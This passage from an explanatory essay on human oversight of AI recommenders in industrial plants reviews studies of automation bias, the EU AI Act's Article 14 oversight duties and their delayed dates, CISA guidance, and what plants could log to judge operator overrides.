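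Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so differences of one or two plant stops may be chance. All four models are also far weaker than the best available in late 2026. The results are a poor guide to how often a current model would stop a plant, but they show that adding a check does not always help. In four scenarios with a loss of cooling, no single action they tested would have kept the plant within its limits. The right advice there was to call for help or shut down in an orderly way, and a recommender needs to be able to give that advice.

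### Which errors people notice

The child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County provides encouraging evidence about human checks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what happened after the county gave its staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call. The highest-risk cases were flagged, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. A software fault sometimes gave the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's real history, so some scores and flags were wrong.

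Staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% if the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. More than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range. These outcomes exist only for families that staff chose to investigate, but they suggest staff had recognized real risk.

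The staff did take the tool into account. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have deserved a flag, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they investigated cases with such scores about as often as cases with correct scores.

Staff in this study were well placed to catch errors. They heard the call and had learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people trained after the tool arrived would do as well. The errors came from wrong inputs, which staff could check before acting by opening the correct records on another screen. The study does not show that staff can tell when a correctly calculated prediction will turn out to be wrong.

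Other experiments have found heavy over-reliance, which researchers call automation bias. It includes acting on wrong advice and missing a problem because the software did not flag it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group graded 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

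Explanations may not solve this. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians, who diagnosed correctly 73% of the time without a model. Seeing predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The drop was 9.1 points when the predictions came with images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model.

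Both experiments used diagnoses, where the truth already exists and an expert could in principle find it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that studies of forecasts have more often found the opposite problem: people ignore a model after seeing it make mistakes, even though it is more accurate than they are. An operator with a forecast could make either mistake. Someone who has just suffered a loss from a wrong mild forecast may ignore the next ten, although a forecast that is right 80% of the time will be wrong one day in five on average.

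### Can oversight rules work?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded from research on human judgment that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can also do harm by giving governments a reason to adopt faulty software and leaving frontline staff to take the blame. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works.

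Staff in the Allegheny study corrected many errors, which partly answers Green's criticism. But their success probably depended on details such as access to the original records, which supports Green's demand for evidence. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal paper, makes the related criticism that European law concentrates on AI suppliers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. The buyer decides how many alarms one operator handles and how much time each decision gets, and a warning in the supplier's manual does not change either.

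Another reply to Green is that people can oversee a model without spotting its wrong predictions. An operator who doesn't know whether the model is right can still refuse an action that would endanger a vaccine delivery, or switch back to the old controller when a monitor shows an unfamiliar state. Green's objection is strongest against rules that rely on people to notice errors when they can see only the model's output.

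### What the official texts require

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for systems that it classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, requires suppliers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits and notice when it behaves abnormally
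- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely.

The last two are largely matters of design, and an inspector could test them by operating the controls and timing the response. The first three depend on what people notice and believe, where the evidence is much less encouraging. The article requires the supplier to make oversight possible, but that does not guarantee that a person will catch a particular error.

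These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products. The National Law Review notes that the 2027 date covers AI in critical infrastructure and the 2028 date covers AI in medical devices.

Many of the recommenders discussed so far may never be subject to Article 14. In critical infrastructure, the high-risk class covers safety components. According to a recital of the new regulation, a system intended solely to optimize performance has no safety function. A recommender that only saves energy in a cooling plant would therefore probably fall outside the class, while one meant to prevent dangerous pressures could fall inside it. The classification depends heavily on the supplier's stated purpose,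 so plant operators should read it before assuming that the law guarantees a way to override the advice.

CISA's guidance covers a wider range of systems but is voluntary. It advises against letting AI control equipment without a person involved and warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also recommends that plants know how many false alarms a model raises compared with the number of real events, and negotiate contracts that let them switch AI features off. The agencies ask operators to seek explanations of a model's decisions, but acknowledge that current explanation tools may not be adequate for industrial equipment, which remains an open question.

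### What to log

A plant that wants to learn whether its overrides help must record more than the advice and the outcome. CISA recommends logging a system's inputs, outputs and times, and giving the AI its own identity in the log so that nobody confuses its actions with a person's. To assess overrides, the log also needs the operator's side of the decision:

1. The time the advice appeared and the time by which the operator had to act.
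2. The inputs as the model received them, with the time each became available, and the model version.
3. The prediction for every action considered, including those the model did not recommend.
4. The operator's own plan, written down before the advice appears.
5. The action taken and the reason for any override, including facts that the model did not have.
6. Any warning, abstention or return to the old controller.
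7. The outcome, the time it arrived and every later revision.

Plants most easily lose the fifth item. A note such as "Vaccine delivery overnight" takes seconds to type, and without it the override looks like a mistake if the day turns out mild. The note also helps an evaluator later correct for the reasons behind the operators' choices. A short list of standard reasons with room for a comment is easier to analyze than free text alone.

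Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues observe in *Managing the unexpected* (2025) that control systems already record manual interventions, but companies rarely analyze them. In their experiment, 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, handled faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, and one of the four groups had help from an AI system. The researchers used the ordinary system logs to find how fast each person reacted, which procedures and process displays they opened, and which alarms they acknowledged or silenced. A plant could use such records to examine acceptances as well as overrides. An operator who accepts a hundred recommendations in a row, each within two seconds and without opening a display, is probably not checking them.

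Evaluators should not judge a logged override by its result alone. Leaving the chiller off despite a hot forecast on a cool morning is the right decision, but it loses money on about a quarter of such days. Costs vary so much that an evaluator would need about 1,600 of these overrides to confirm the average saving of 4, which would take a single plant 37 years to collect. Plants can pool their records if they use the same reasons for overrides. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, a minimum that is far too short for this purpose.

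Operators can also make the records more informative by sometimes tossing a coin when the decision is close and both actions are safe. If the probability of heat is between 25% and 32%, the wrong choice costs at most 5 on average, so tossing a coin costs at most 2.5. The records then include outcomes for both actions in similar conditions, and each action has a known probability of being chosen.
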